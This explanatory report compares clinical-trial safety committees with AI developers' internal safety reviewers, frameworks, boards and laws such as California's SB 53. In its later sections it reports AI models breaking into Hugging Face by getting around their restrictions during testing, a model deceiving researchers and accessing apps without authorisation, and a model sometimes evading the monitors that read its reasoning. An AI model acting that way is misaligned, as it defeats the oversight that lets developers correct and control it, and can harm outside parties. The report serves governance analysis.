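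FDA expects a DMC to consider adding a warning to the consent form and asking people already in the trial to consent again. An ethics board can also ask that participants get more information if it would add meaningfully to their protection. Consent forms commonly promise to tell participants about any finding that might change their minds about staying in the trial. The company would find this promise very hard to keep while continuing the trial. Few patients would sign a new form stating that the DMC had advised stopping because more people were dying on the drug, and it is hard to see how anyone could give informed consent on a form that left this out.

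### Why marketing approval may matter more than any order

A clinical hold delays the company, but without FDA approval it can't sell the drug in the United States. The trial in dispute is the evidence it was planning to submit for that approval.

The company also sends its safety reports to the FDA division that reviews the IND, and arranges meetings about the later marketing application with that same division. Managers who dismiss a warning about deaths will need the division's trust a few years later.

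By the end of the trial, FDA reviewers can read nearly everything. FDA can ask for the minutes of the DMC's closed sessions and the electronic data behind each interim analysis, and it recommends that sponsors archive those data. A sponsor might keep its refusal quiet while the trial is running, but it has to expect questions about it afterward.

The burden of proof also shifts to the company when it seeks approval. FDA must find that the risk to patients is unreasonable before it can impose a safety hold, but the company must show that its drug is safe and effective before FDA can approve it. Any doubt about the deaths counts against the company, and FDA can refuse approval without proving, or even alleging, that the company did anything wrong.

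A refusal can also undermine the trial's value as evidence, because the managers have now seen results split by treatment arm. If they later changed what the trial measured or which patients they analysed, FDA would have to consider whether they chose the change to suit those results. The agency warns that even the impression of this can severely damage a trial's credibility.

In the invented case, the managers would risk patients' lives, a clinical hold and lawsuits by continuing, with almost no chance of showing that the drug reduces deaths. Suppose the trial was designed to have a 90% chance of detecting the hoped-for benefit. With 190 deaths against 150 at the halfway point, the chance of finishing with a statistically significant reduction in deaths is about 0.4%, even if the drug works as well as hoped from then on.

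This is probably the main reason sponsors take advice to stop for harm so seriously, although nobody seems to have measured it. But it has limits. A university comparing two old drugs may have no application to lose. A small company with a single product may go bankrupt if the trial stops, so the threat of a later rejection adds little. Argos was close to that position when it continued against advice. The approval decision also comes after the trial has ended, so it can deter managers beforehand but can't protect patients taking the drug if the managers go ahead anyway.

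### Europe and the international standard

In the European Union, national authorities have similar powers. Within its own territory, each country where a trial is running can suspend it, withdraw its authorisation or order changes, so a sponsor with hospitals in ten countries may have to satisfy ten authorities. The European regulators' agency warns that a committee may contact regulators directly, in which case they would learn of a refusal even if the company didn't report it.

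The international guideline on running trials, ICH E6(R3), adds no sanction of its own, and regulators have to enforce good practice through their own laws. The International Council for Harmonisation, the body of regulators and drug companies behind the guideline, has since adopted a second annex, but it has little bearing on refusals. *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, describes the annex as being about collecting data from a wider range of sources, including trials that take place largely away from hospitals.

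### Where the advice has little behind it

All of this assumes that the trial has a data monitoring committee (DMC), which FDA's rules seldom require. FDA's 2024 draft guidance strongly recommends a DMC wherever patients risk death or serious illness, but a sponsor can decline, and then there may be nobody outside the company comparing results between the trial's arms.

A sponsor might also try to remove a committee whose advice it disliked. The draft guidance suggests that charters include procedures for removing members or disbanding the committee, and for telling FDA the reasons. This would make it harder for a sponsor to hide why it had done so. But the guidance isn't binding, and sponsors may use another approach as long as they obey the underlying regulations.

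Regulators and ethics boards have the least power to back advice to stop for futility. Suppose the invented trial had 170 deaths in each arm at the halfway point, and the committee advised stopping because the drug was unlikely to show a benefit. The drug would appear no more dangerous than placebo, so the company would have nothing to put in a fast safety report, and FDA would have trouble calling the risk unreasonable. FDA can put a trial on hold when earlier studies strongly suggest that the drug doesn't work, but only if the trial isn't designed to be adequate and well controlled. This power doesn't normally cover a large randomized trial with a DMC.

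FDA can take the more drastic step of proposing to terminate the IND of a drug in mid- or late-stage testing if there is "convincing evidence that the drug is not effective". A forecast made halfway through a trial will seldom be that convincing, especially when the company can defend a more hopeful one.

The agency might not hear about the advice for some time. Sponsors must file an annual report within 60 days of the IND's anniversary, briefly describing any interim results they know. If the committee gave its advice just after an anniversary, the next report might not be due for 14 months. A company that, unlike Argos, preferred to say nothing could treat well over a hundred more patients before then.

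## Who decides when an AI developer's safety reviewers object?

Company leaders decide. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the chief executive can reject the safety reviewers' advice or act without waiting for it. At Anthropic, the maker of Claude, the chief executive decides together with the employee responsible for the company's safety policy. The board of directors can step in at either company, but neither policy gives an outside body the power to halt a release the way the FDA can halt a trial.

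These rules come from each developer's frontier AI framework, a published document on how the developer assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. AI developers wrote these rules themselves and revise them often, whereas trial sponsors work under rules that regulators wrote.

### How an objection reaches OpenAI's chief executive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It defines two levels of dangerous ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing a model at the High level, which significantly increases an existing risk. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat and also needs safeguards during development.

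At OpenAI, the reviewers are the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes as a group of internal safety leaders from across the company. Suppose OpenAI has built a model that can help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, which puts it at the High level. Staff send the SAG a report on the model's abilities, then another on the planned safeguards, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. Testers got past the model's refusals in 6 of 200 attempts. The SAG considers that too many and recommends offering the model only to vetted laboratories until the refusals improve, but the chief executive wants to release it to everyone next week.

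At this stage the SAG can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a narrower release. The listed options don't include advising OpenAI to abandon the model outright. OpenAI also wants the SAG's recommendations to be as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible while still reducing the risk. Such advice is easier to accept than advice to end a trial. Even if OpenAI's leaders accepted nearly all of it, we would learn little about the SAG's influence, for the same reason that we learn little about a DMC's influence when its advice to continue a trial is followed.

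Under Appendix B of the framework, "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a person they designate, makes all final decisions, including whether to release a model and how much remaining risk to accept. In the invented case, the chief executive can reject the SAG's recommendation.

The chief executive could reject the SAG's advice without necessarily breaking the framework. OpenAI has promised not to release a High model unless its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Staff set a pass mark for each safeguard, but there is no numerical limit on overall risk. The SAG assesses whether the remaining risk is too high, and the chief executive can disagree, perhaps by arguing that monitoring would catch the few users who got past the model's refusals.

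The chief executive also has a good deal of control over the SAG. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, and chooses the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation. In OpenAI's words, "the SAG does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Trial sponsors usually pick and pay their committees too, but a DMC's members are outside experts with careers elsewhere, while the SAG's members work for the chief executive, whom they advise.

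The SAG does make some decisions itself. It approves the descriptions of how each kind of harm might come about, settles doubts about whether the framework covers a model, and can ask for deeper testing. These powers affect what the chief executive is told, and a leader who ignored a formal finding that a model had reached the High level would have more to explain than one who had never received it.

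### Who would find out about a refusal at OpenAI

OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning. Appendix B does not require the chief executive to record reasons for rejecting those decisions. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, commits the company to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable.

Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive. In the invented case, an engineer could compare that summary with the release, see that the chief executive had rejected the advice, and raise a concern through the company's channel. But the framework allows the chief executive to reject advice, so the rejection alone would not be a violation for the company to correct.

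The public would learn less. For major releases, OpenAI publishes its test results and its reasons for releasing the model, though it may redact them to protect safety or intellectual property. It does not promise to publish the SAG's recommendation. The company could therefore explain why it considered its safeguards sufficient without disclosing that its own reviewers had disagreed, much as a trial sponsor can report extra deaths without mentioning that its DMC advised stopping.

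In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would work inside the company to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangements include discussions with employees, a process for resolving disputes, and rules on publication. Assessors who talk to staff on site are much more likely to hear about a rejected recommendation than anyone reading a published report. Whether the public hears about it would depend on the publication rules.

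### The rewrite of OpenAI's rules

OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it would revise the framework. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. There was also early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the framework dated back to 2023.

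OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the April 2025 framework, so the rules in Appendix B seem to be still in force. *Path to Astra*, which confirmed on September 1 that the model had reached the Critical level, still linked to the announcement of that framework. OpenAI's list of safety news, *Safety*, showed no replacement among its posts from early October to November 9.

In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but Astra became Critical before the update. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but the framework didn't describe them. OpenAI had to work them out when the model already existed, when commercial pressure to call them adequate is greatest.

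The August announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), gives staff a way to stop work inside the company but no new rules on who decides about releases. An automated system now monitors the training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models when they can use tools, and since August 7 it has also had to monitor every other use of Astra with tools. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

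Under the new rule, work stops when there is doubt, whereas the chief executive can go ahead with a release despite the SAG's doubts. The rule covers sudden security alarms, not release decisions, but it shows that OpenAI is willing to let people below the chief executive stop valuable work when the danger is immediate.

### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) make the decision. The RSO is the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects a majority of the board.

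If the chief executive and the RSO must both agree to a release, the RSO can block it by withholding consent, which would make the RSO more than an adviser. Nobody on OpenAI's SAG can do this. But the RSO is an employee, and may find it harder to refuse the chief executive than an outside expert would.

Safety tests often don't settle the question, so someone has to make a judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model so as not to rely on those assessments alone. It matters a great deal who decides in such cases, because honest people can reach opposite conclusions from unclear evidence.

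The policy is stricter about comparisons with competitors. If Anthropic finds a real danger in a new model but rival models already on sale carry nearly the same danger, the company's leaders could defend the release on the ground that it would add little to the total risk. When a case rests heavily on this comparison, the board and the LTBT must both approve it. The extra step is sensible because some competitor will nearly always have weaker safeguards, and if every developer used the argument, safeguards would weaken across the industry.

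OpenAI's framework allows a similar adjustment without anyone else's approval if OpenAI rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and judges that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. If two companies both followed this rule, neither could weaken its safeguards below the other's, but a careless third company could still lead both to lower theirs to just above its own level. Anthropic's approach depends less on its leaders' judgment, because people who didn't make the original decision have to be persuaded.

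### What the trust can do

Since April 2026, the LTBT has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company quantifies the risks from all its deployed models. Anthropic selects the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval, and must brief the trust regularly. The approval requirement is an improvement on the usual arrangement in medicine, where a sponsor can generally choose its DMC without anyone's approval. A critical outside review would make it harder for the trust to accept company leaders' account without question.

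The trust's greatest power is over the board. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, but public shareholders have almost no control. According to an October 2026 Fortune article on the company's share structure, the trust elects most of the directors, and the seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The trust's power has no end date, though an amendment could change it.

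Investors who wanted a faster release therefore couldn't replace the board to get one. But the trust could gradually fill the board with directors who take the reviewers' side, though this is a slow way to influence a release planned for next week. Because the trust picks most of the board, the two approvals needed for a case based on competitors are also not fully independent.

Anthropic can also change the policy itself, and published five versions between February and July 2026. In October 2024, after reviewing its first year under the policy, the company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushed work. The extension may well have been reasonable, but Anthropic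 only had to publish and explain it, while a trial sponsor that wanted to check its patients half as often would generally have to take the change to FDA and the ethics boards.

Anthropic's leaders can always be more cautious than the policy requires, and version 3.1 explicitly allows them to pause development whenever they consider it appropriate. As with trial sponsors, the hard case is when leaders want to proceed despite reviewers' objections.

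### Other developers

Four other large developers published frameworks in 2025 that also kept the decision inside the company. Microsoft's framework of February 2025 gave the decision to executive officers or their delegates, who would act on a written recommendation. Meta's, from the same month, gave it to a leadership team that could approve a release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. xAI's framework of August 2025 was less specific about releases and made designated "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks.

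Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework required a corporate governance body to approve the safety case for a model with dangerous capabilities before its general release. A safety case is a written, structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Under that wording, the release would be held up if the body never reached a conclusion, an outcome OpenAI rules out. Google DeepMind also aimed to inform government authorities if a model posed a serious, unmitigated risk to the public. Any of these four companies may have changed its rules since.

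The table compares the more recent rules at OpenAI and Anthropic with those for an American drug trial.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Drug trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises? | The SAG, whose members leadership appoints | Staff, and outside reviewers if the LTBT requests them | The DMC, whose members the sponsor usually picks |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the RSO | The sponsor |
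| Who can overrule? | The board | The board; it and the LTBT must approve cases resting heavily on competitors' risks | FDA and the ethics boards can stop the trial |
| Must anyone record reasons? | The SAG's reasons, and a justification for accepting the risk | Risk Reports set out the company's assessment | The DMC advises in writing; the sponsor need not report its reasons for refusing |
| Who outside management learns of a refusal? | The board's safety committee if it asks; possibly the embedded assessors | The board and the LTBT learn of the decision afterwards | FDA and investigators must learn of significant new risks, but not of the refusal itself |

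### Why a board is a weaker check than a regulator

When an AI developer's board reverses its chief executive's decision, the check is still internal to the company. The closest equivalent in medicine is Novo Nordisk's internal safety committee, which makes the final decision when a data monitoring committee recommends ending a trial. That committee may decide well, but it doesn't replace the FDA.

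At OpenAI, the job belongs to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the nonprofit's board, which also has powers under agreements with state attorneys general. The Preparedness Framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions and demand reports. The board may then reverse a decision or order a different course. But Appendix B doesn't require the chief executive to tell the committee about a rejected recommendation. In the invented case, the committee might have to ask about the rejection during the week before the release, and the appendix doesn't require OpenAI to delay the release until the committee has an answer.

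Anthropic's rule is better on this point because the board and the trust learn of the decision without having to ask, but they still learn of it afterwards. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, so a late reversal would protect people from further misuse, though not from a user who had already obtained instructions for a weapon. If a developer has released the model's weights, the files needed to run it, it cannot withdraw the model because other people have copies.

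Directors can dismiss a chief executive, which is a more personal threat than anything FDA can do to a drug company's managers. But directors also have more to lose than FDA does, because they are responsible for the company's future as well as its safety, and a delay that lets a competitor get ahead harms the company. FDA loses nothing when a drug fails. It also receives safety reports directly from sponsors, while a board gets most of its information from the executives whose decision it is reviewing.

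### The case for letting executives decide

The Preparedness Framework does not fully defend leaving the decision with the chief executive, but it suggests some reasons for doing so. The ban on filibusters points to a worry about deadlock. A group whose consent was required could stop a release by asking for one more test, without arguing that the model was dangerous. OpenAI now releases models often, and each release would carry this risk.

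A deadline would deal with the worry about delay and weaken the reviewers less than letting leaders skip them altogether. OpenAI could give the SAG ten days, say, and let the chief executive go ahead if it hadn't answered by then. Novo Nordisk already holds its DMCs to a short deadline.

Executives also have to weigh a model's benefits and competing uses of resources, while the SAG's job is to assess the risk of severe harm. A model that could help an attacker find security flaws could also help a hospital fix them. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run, and only the company's leaders can decide to commit that much. These are good reasons for someone with a wider view to make the decision, but they don't justify leaving a refusal unexplained, since a chief executive who has weighed the benefits against the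 SAG's objection could explain the decision in writing.

The best argument for leaving the final decision with the company, as with trial sponsors, is that it is legally responsible for what it releases in a way that the SAG's members are not. In medicine, this argument works because a regulator backs the advice and can act when a sponsor's interests distort its judgment. A developer's framework can't create a regulator, so the strength of the argument depends on the law outside the company.

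Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, objects to the arrangement even when it produces a cautious result. After OpenAI cancelled a planned release over poor results in alignment tests, Jackson gave the company credit but argued that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether its potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A company that can withhold a model on its own authority can also release one. Giving the SAG a veto would not meet this objection, because the chief executive would still choose who held it.

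## What has happened when AI safety reviewers asked for a delay?

In the very few cases on public record, OpenAI has mostly delayed a model when its reviewers or researchers had doubts about it. The record seldom shows who advised what. At other companies, some products went ahead without the reviewers' approval or against their advice.

### Two formal requests at OpenAI

The best evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk claimed that they had abandoned the company's charitable mission in order to enrich insiders, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of OpenAI's nonprofit board, testified at the trial in May 2026.

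Kolter told the court that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) live coverage for The Verge. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by members of two advocacy groups that watch OpenAI's restructuring, quotes more of the transcript. Kolter said the committee had many other times asked for information or more data before its final review, which also ended up delaying the model. He said that nobody had pushed back.

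The company delayed when the SSC asked it to, and the public found out because the committee's chair testified under oath in a lawsuit. The published quotations don't identify the models or give the dates, reasons or lengths of the delays. Neither request could have been about the slowdown of OpenAI's Astra model described below, because that came three months after the testimony.

Kolter is one of the few people who would know about a refusal, and lying under oath is a crime. But Kolter had good reason to present the committee as effective, because it was Kolter's own committee and the trial was about whether OpenAI had neglected its mission. The statement about pushback is also one member's impression, much like the answers in the 2014 survey of trial monitors.

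The SSC also has more power than a DMC, because OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general let it require safeguards, up to halting a release. Its requests therefore resemble FDA's attempts to settle a problem with a sponsor before ordering a clinical hold. OpenAI may have agreed to the delays because it expected an order if it refused. The two delays are therefore weak evidence about the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whose advice OpenAI's leaders can reject.

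Delays caused by reviewers' questions may matter more than formal delays. OpenAI's rules prevent the SAG from holding up a decision, but models seem to have waited while the SSC got answers to its questions. A committee whose review has to finish before a release can slow the release without making a formal request that the company could refuse.

### Why two out of two is not a compliance rate

Two granted requests are too few to show how often OpenAI's leaders comply. If they granted only half of all requests, they would still grant the first two a quarter of the time. At 95% confidence, two out of two rules out only compliance rates below about 22%.

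Even that calculation is too generous, because it treats the requests as a random sample when the committee chose when to ask. Its members may have asked only when they expected the company to agree. A useful count would include every release that a member wanted to delay, even if the committee made no request.

The length of a delay matters too. If the committee wanted two months and settled for two weeks, its chair could truthfully describe the result as a delay without pushback. Counting a DMC's negotiated compromise as accepted advice has the same problem.

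### Who slowed down Astra?

Late on August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The company had already stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It held back its largest planned training run until August 28.

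On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, four weeks after the first warning.

When OpenAI released Astra, it initially limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. It also added monitoring that can stop a task if the model seems to be doing something unauthorized, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests more often. In one set of tests, where attackers tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

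At a refusal rate of 91.5%, about 17 in every 200 of these deliberately difficult requests got through, although other safeguards might have caught them. The SAG is supposed to advise on questions such as whether that rate is good enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, contains another possible ground for objection. When testers instructed Astra to evade the automated monitors that read its written reasoning, it sometimes succeeded, and its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

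OpenAI's announcements of August 7, August 18 and September 1 do not mention the SAG or the SSC. The SAG presumably gave advice, since that is its job. It may have asked for the pause that OpenAI announced, or for a much longer one that the leaders rejected. Because both possibilities fit the published facts, the slowdown shows that OpenAI was willing to accept a delay, but it does not show that OpenAI was following its reviewers' advice.

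OpenAI announced the slowdown publicly. It also told the US government, and a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as voluntary. Axios thought OpenAI might be the first leading AI developer to commit to slowing work on one of its own models because of the model's cyber abilities.

### The model that researchers objected to

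Later that month, objections from inside OpenAI did help to stop a release. The company had planned to launch an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but said on September 28 that it was holding the model back because of security concerns raised by its researchers, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but the company had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour.

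*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's original report that the model failed to follow instructions in testing and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. Gangwar described the launch as cancelled, while NPR called it delayed. Neither account says who made the decision, and it isn't clear whether the researchers' concerns went through the SAG.

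This is the best public evidence that people below the chief executive can influence a release at OpenAI. But the decision was easier than it looks, for much the same reason as Pfizer's decision to drop torcetrapib. A model that ignores instructions and deceives its makers is a poor product, and customers would soon have found out. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so it already had a strong new model to sell. The announcement also came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure over possible abuse of its models.

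A harder test would be a model that customers love and that follows instructions well, but whose reasoning has become so difficult to monitor that the SAG no longer trusts the test results. Holding it back would cost the company a great deal, and the danger would be much harder to demonstrate to outsiders.

### What the reviewers knew before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during testing. It said that the SSC was overseeing the investigation and that staff were regularly briefing the committee on new controls. A week later, it said it would go through the completed review with the SSC and the SAG.

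All of this consultation came after the break-in. OpenAI's public statements don't show whether either group knew about the earlier warning signs, and Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the SSC played any part in the decisions that led to the incident.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team noticed models getting around their restrictions. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand how significant those observations were. Earlier, on June 27, staff responding to suspicious activity had linked it to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required", according to the company's technical report, which Not For Private Gain quotes. After the July 5 incident, OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing within days.

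Following safety advice does not protect against harm when the advice is wrong. June 27 would still count as a success in a tally of how often OpenAI follows such advice, because the responders advised against stopping the tests and the tests continued.

The larger problem was that the people with the power to stop the tests apparently never had all the information. A DMC receives reports at planned intervals, whether or not anyone at the sponsor is worried, but OpenAI's reviewers seem to have depended on staff to notice and report problems. The company's automated monitors could have helped, but they were not running on these tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

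OpenAI has since set clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Its summary of these rules doesn't include a duty to tell the SAG or the SSC. Without such a duty, the reviewers could again learn of a problem too late to ask for a delay.

Hugging Face first disclosed the break-in publicly on July 16. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own models on July 20. Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies then pressed OpenAI for more details. OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, and the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation the same day. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, pointed out that outsiders still depend on what companies volunteer about such incidents.

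Reviewers also depend on employees willing to speak up. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the SSC, the SAG and another advisory council. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told the committees that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. They denied leaking information to the press and said their contacts with outside experts had been part of their jobs.

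The letter gives only one side of an employment dispute and doesn't prove that anyone has kept quiet. But it identifies a weakness that a count of granted requests would miss. If employees stop reporting problems, the SSC will have fewer reasons to ask for delays, and the company could still grant every request it receives.

The three also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety assessors inside the company. OpenAI announced a pilot the following month. Altman had promised this access in September, before the firings, so the letter may have had little to do with the pilot.

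### Going around the reviewers

A company can also skip the review, so that it never has to refuse a request for delay. In 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft, then its main investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a "Reckless" Race for Dominance* (Roose, 2024) that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine containing an early GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4 and later acknowledged that it had. It opened the new Bing to the public in February 2023.

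Microsoft began the test before the board had reviewed it, so nobody on the board had asked for a delay. The public learned about it more than a year later, from a former employee.

The board came up again at Musk's trial when Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Campbell did not think the model in question had posed a huge risk. She wanted the company to set strong precedents while the stakes were low, with safety processes that it would follow reliably.

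Microsoft's test may have done no harm, but it showed that a right of approval gives little protection if a partner can launch before asking. A company that began testing an unapproved drug in Americans without the FDA's permission would be breaking the law, whereas Microsoft had only broken an arrangement with a business partner that depended on its money.

The clearest report of a refusal concerns Google. In March 2023, two Google employees who reviewed AI products recommended blocking the release of Bard, its new chatbot, because they thought it wasn't ready. The New York Times' *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (2023) reported, citing people familiar with the process, that their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks. Gennai disputed this, saying that the reviewers were not supposed to judge whether an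 experiment should go ahead, and that the changes had corrected mistakes and listed further risks. Google opened Bard to the public that month as an experiment.

If the report is accurate, the senior leaders who approved the launch might never have seen the advice they were rejecting. A DMC's written recommendation is harder to lose, because it goes directly to someone at the sponsor with the authority to act, and the committee can check what happened to it. The case is weak evidence of what would happen at Google now, because it is old and Google has since adopted a formal framework for severe risks.

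Anthropic itself disclosed comparable advice in the system card it published with Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research, one of the outside groups now working inside OpenAI, tested an early version of the model and found that it deceived people so often that Apollo advised against releasing it, even for use within Anthropic. Anthropic kept training the model, said it had largely fixed the underlying problem, and released a later version in May 2025.

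In a sense Anthropic followed the advice, since the version it sold was not the one Apollo had warned about. That also made the warning easier to publish. It would have been much harder to publish a warning about the final version and still release it.

### How publicity distorts the record

The way these cases became public makes it even harder to tell how often developers follow advice. A company has good reason to announce that it delayed a model for safety, as OpenAI did with Astra, or that it fixed a problem an outside tester found. It has no such reason to announce that it rejected a warning, so refusals tend to become public through leaks and former employees, if at all. Most of the recent cases also come from OpenAI, partly because Musk sued it, so they can't show whether reviewers at Anthropic or Google ask for delays more often, or are granted them more often.

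Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the SSC in September 2026, has proposed a stricter standard. He argued that outsiders should judge OpenAI and every other developer by behaviour and results they can verify. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

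The SSC's two formal delays don't yet meet that standard, because the chair's word is the only evidence outsiders have of them. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee has used its powers. For each request, OpenAI would need to state only the model, how long a delay the committee wanted, how long a delay it got, and the reason. OpenAI could leave out sensitive technical details and still let outsiders check whether it had done what its reviewers asked.

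## Which laws and agreements now stand behind AI safety reviewers?

No law in force appears to require an AI developer to follow its safety reviewers' advice, or to give reasons for rejecting it. California can penalize a developer for breaking the framework the developer published, and the European Union can have a dangerous model withdrawn, but neither enforces the reviewers' advice. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of OpenAI's nonprofit board comes closest to having binding authority. Agreements that OpenAI made with two state attorneys general in 2025 allow the SSC to halt a release.

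| | Main duty or power | What it attaches to | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework | The company's own framework | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Nearly the same duty | The company's own framework | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
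| EU AI Act | Developers must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" | The risk from the model | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable | The company's framework and its reasons for going ahead | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware | The SSC may require safeguards or halt a release | The SSC's own decisions | In force since October 2025 |

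### What California enforces

SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Their frameworks must address catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The law lists the topics the frameworks must cover, including how developers judge their safeguards before a release and how they use outside assessors, but it lets each developer choose what to promise on each topic.

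Not For Private Gain quotes a statute under which a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

In the invented case discussed earlier, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) wants to offer a model only to vetted laboratories, and the chief executive releases it to everyone. Rejecting the advice would not by itself break SB 53, because OpenAI's own rules allow it. The attorney general would have to show that OpenAI had broken some other promise. The SAG's written objection would be useful evidence, but only if the attorney general found out about it.

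SB 53 requires large developers to make several kinds of reports, none of which has to mention that a reviewer objected. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

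SB 53's definition of an incident is also narrow. Most of its categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models caused none of these. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover the break-in and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considered the omission a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

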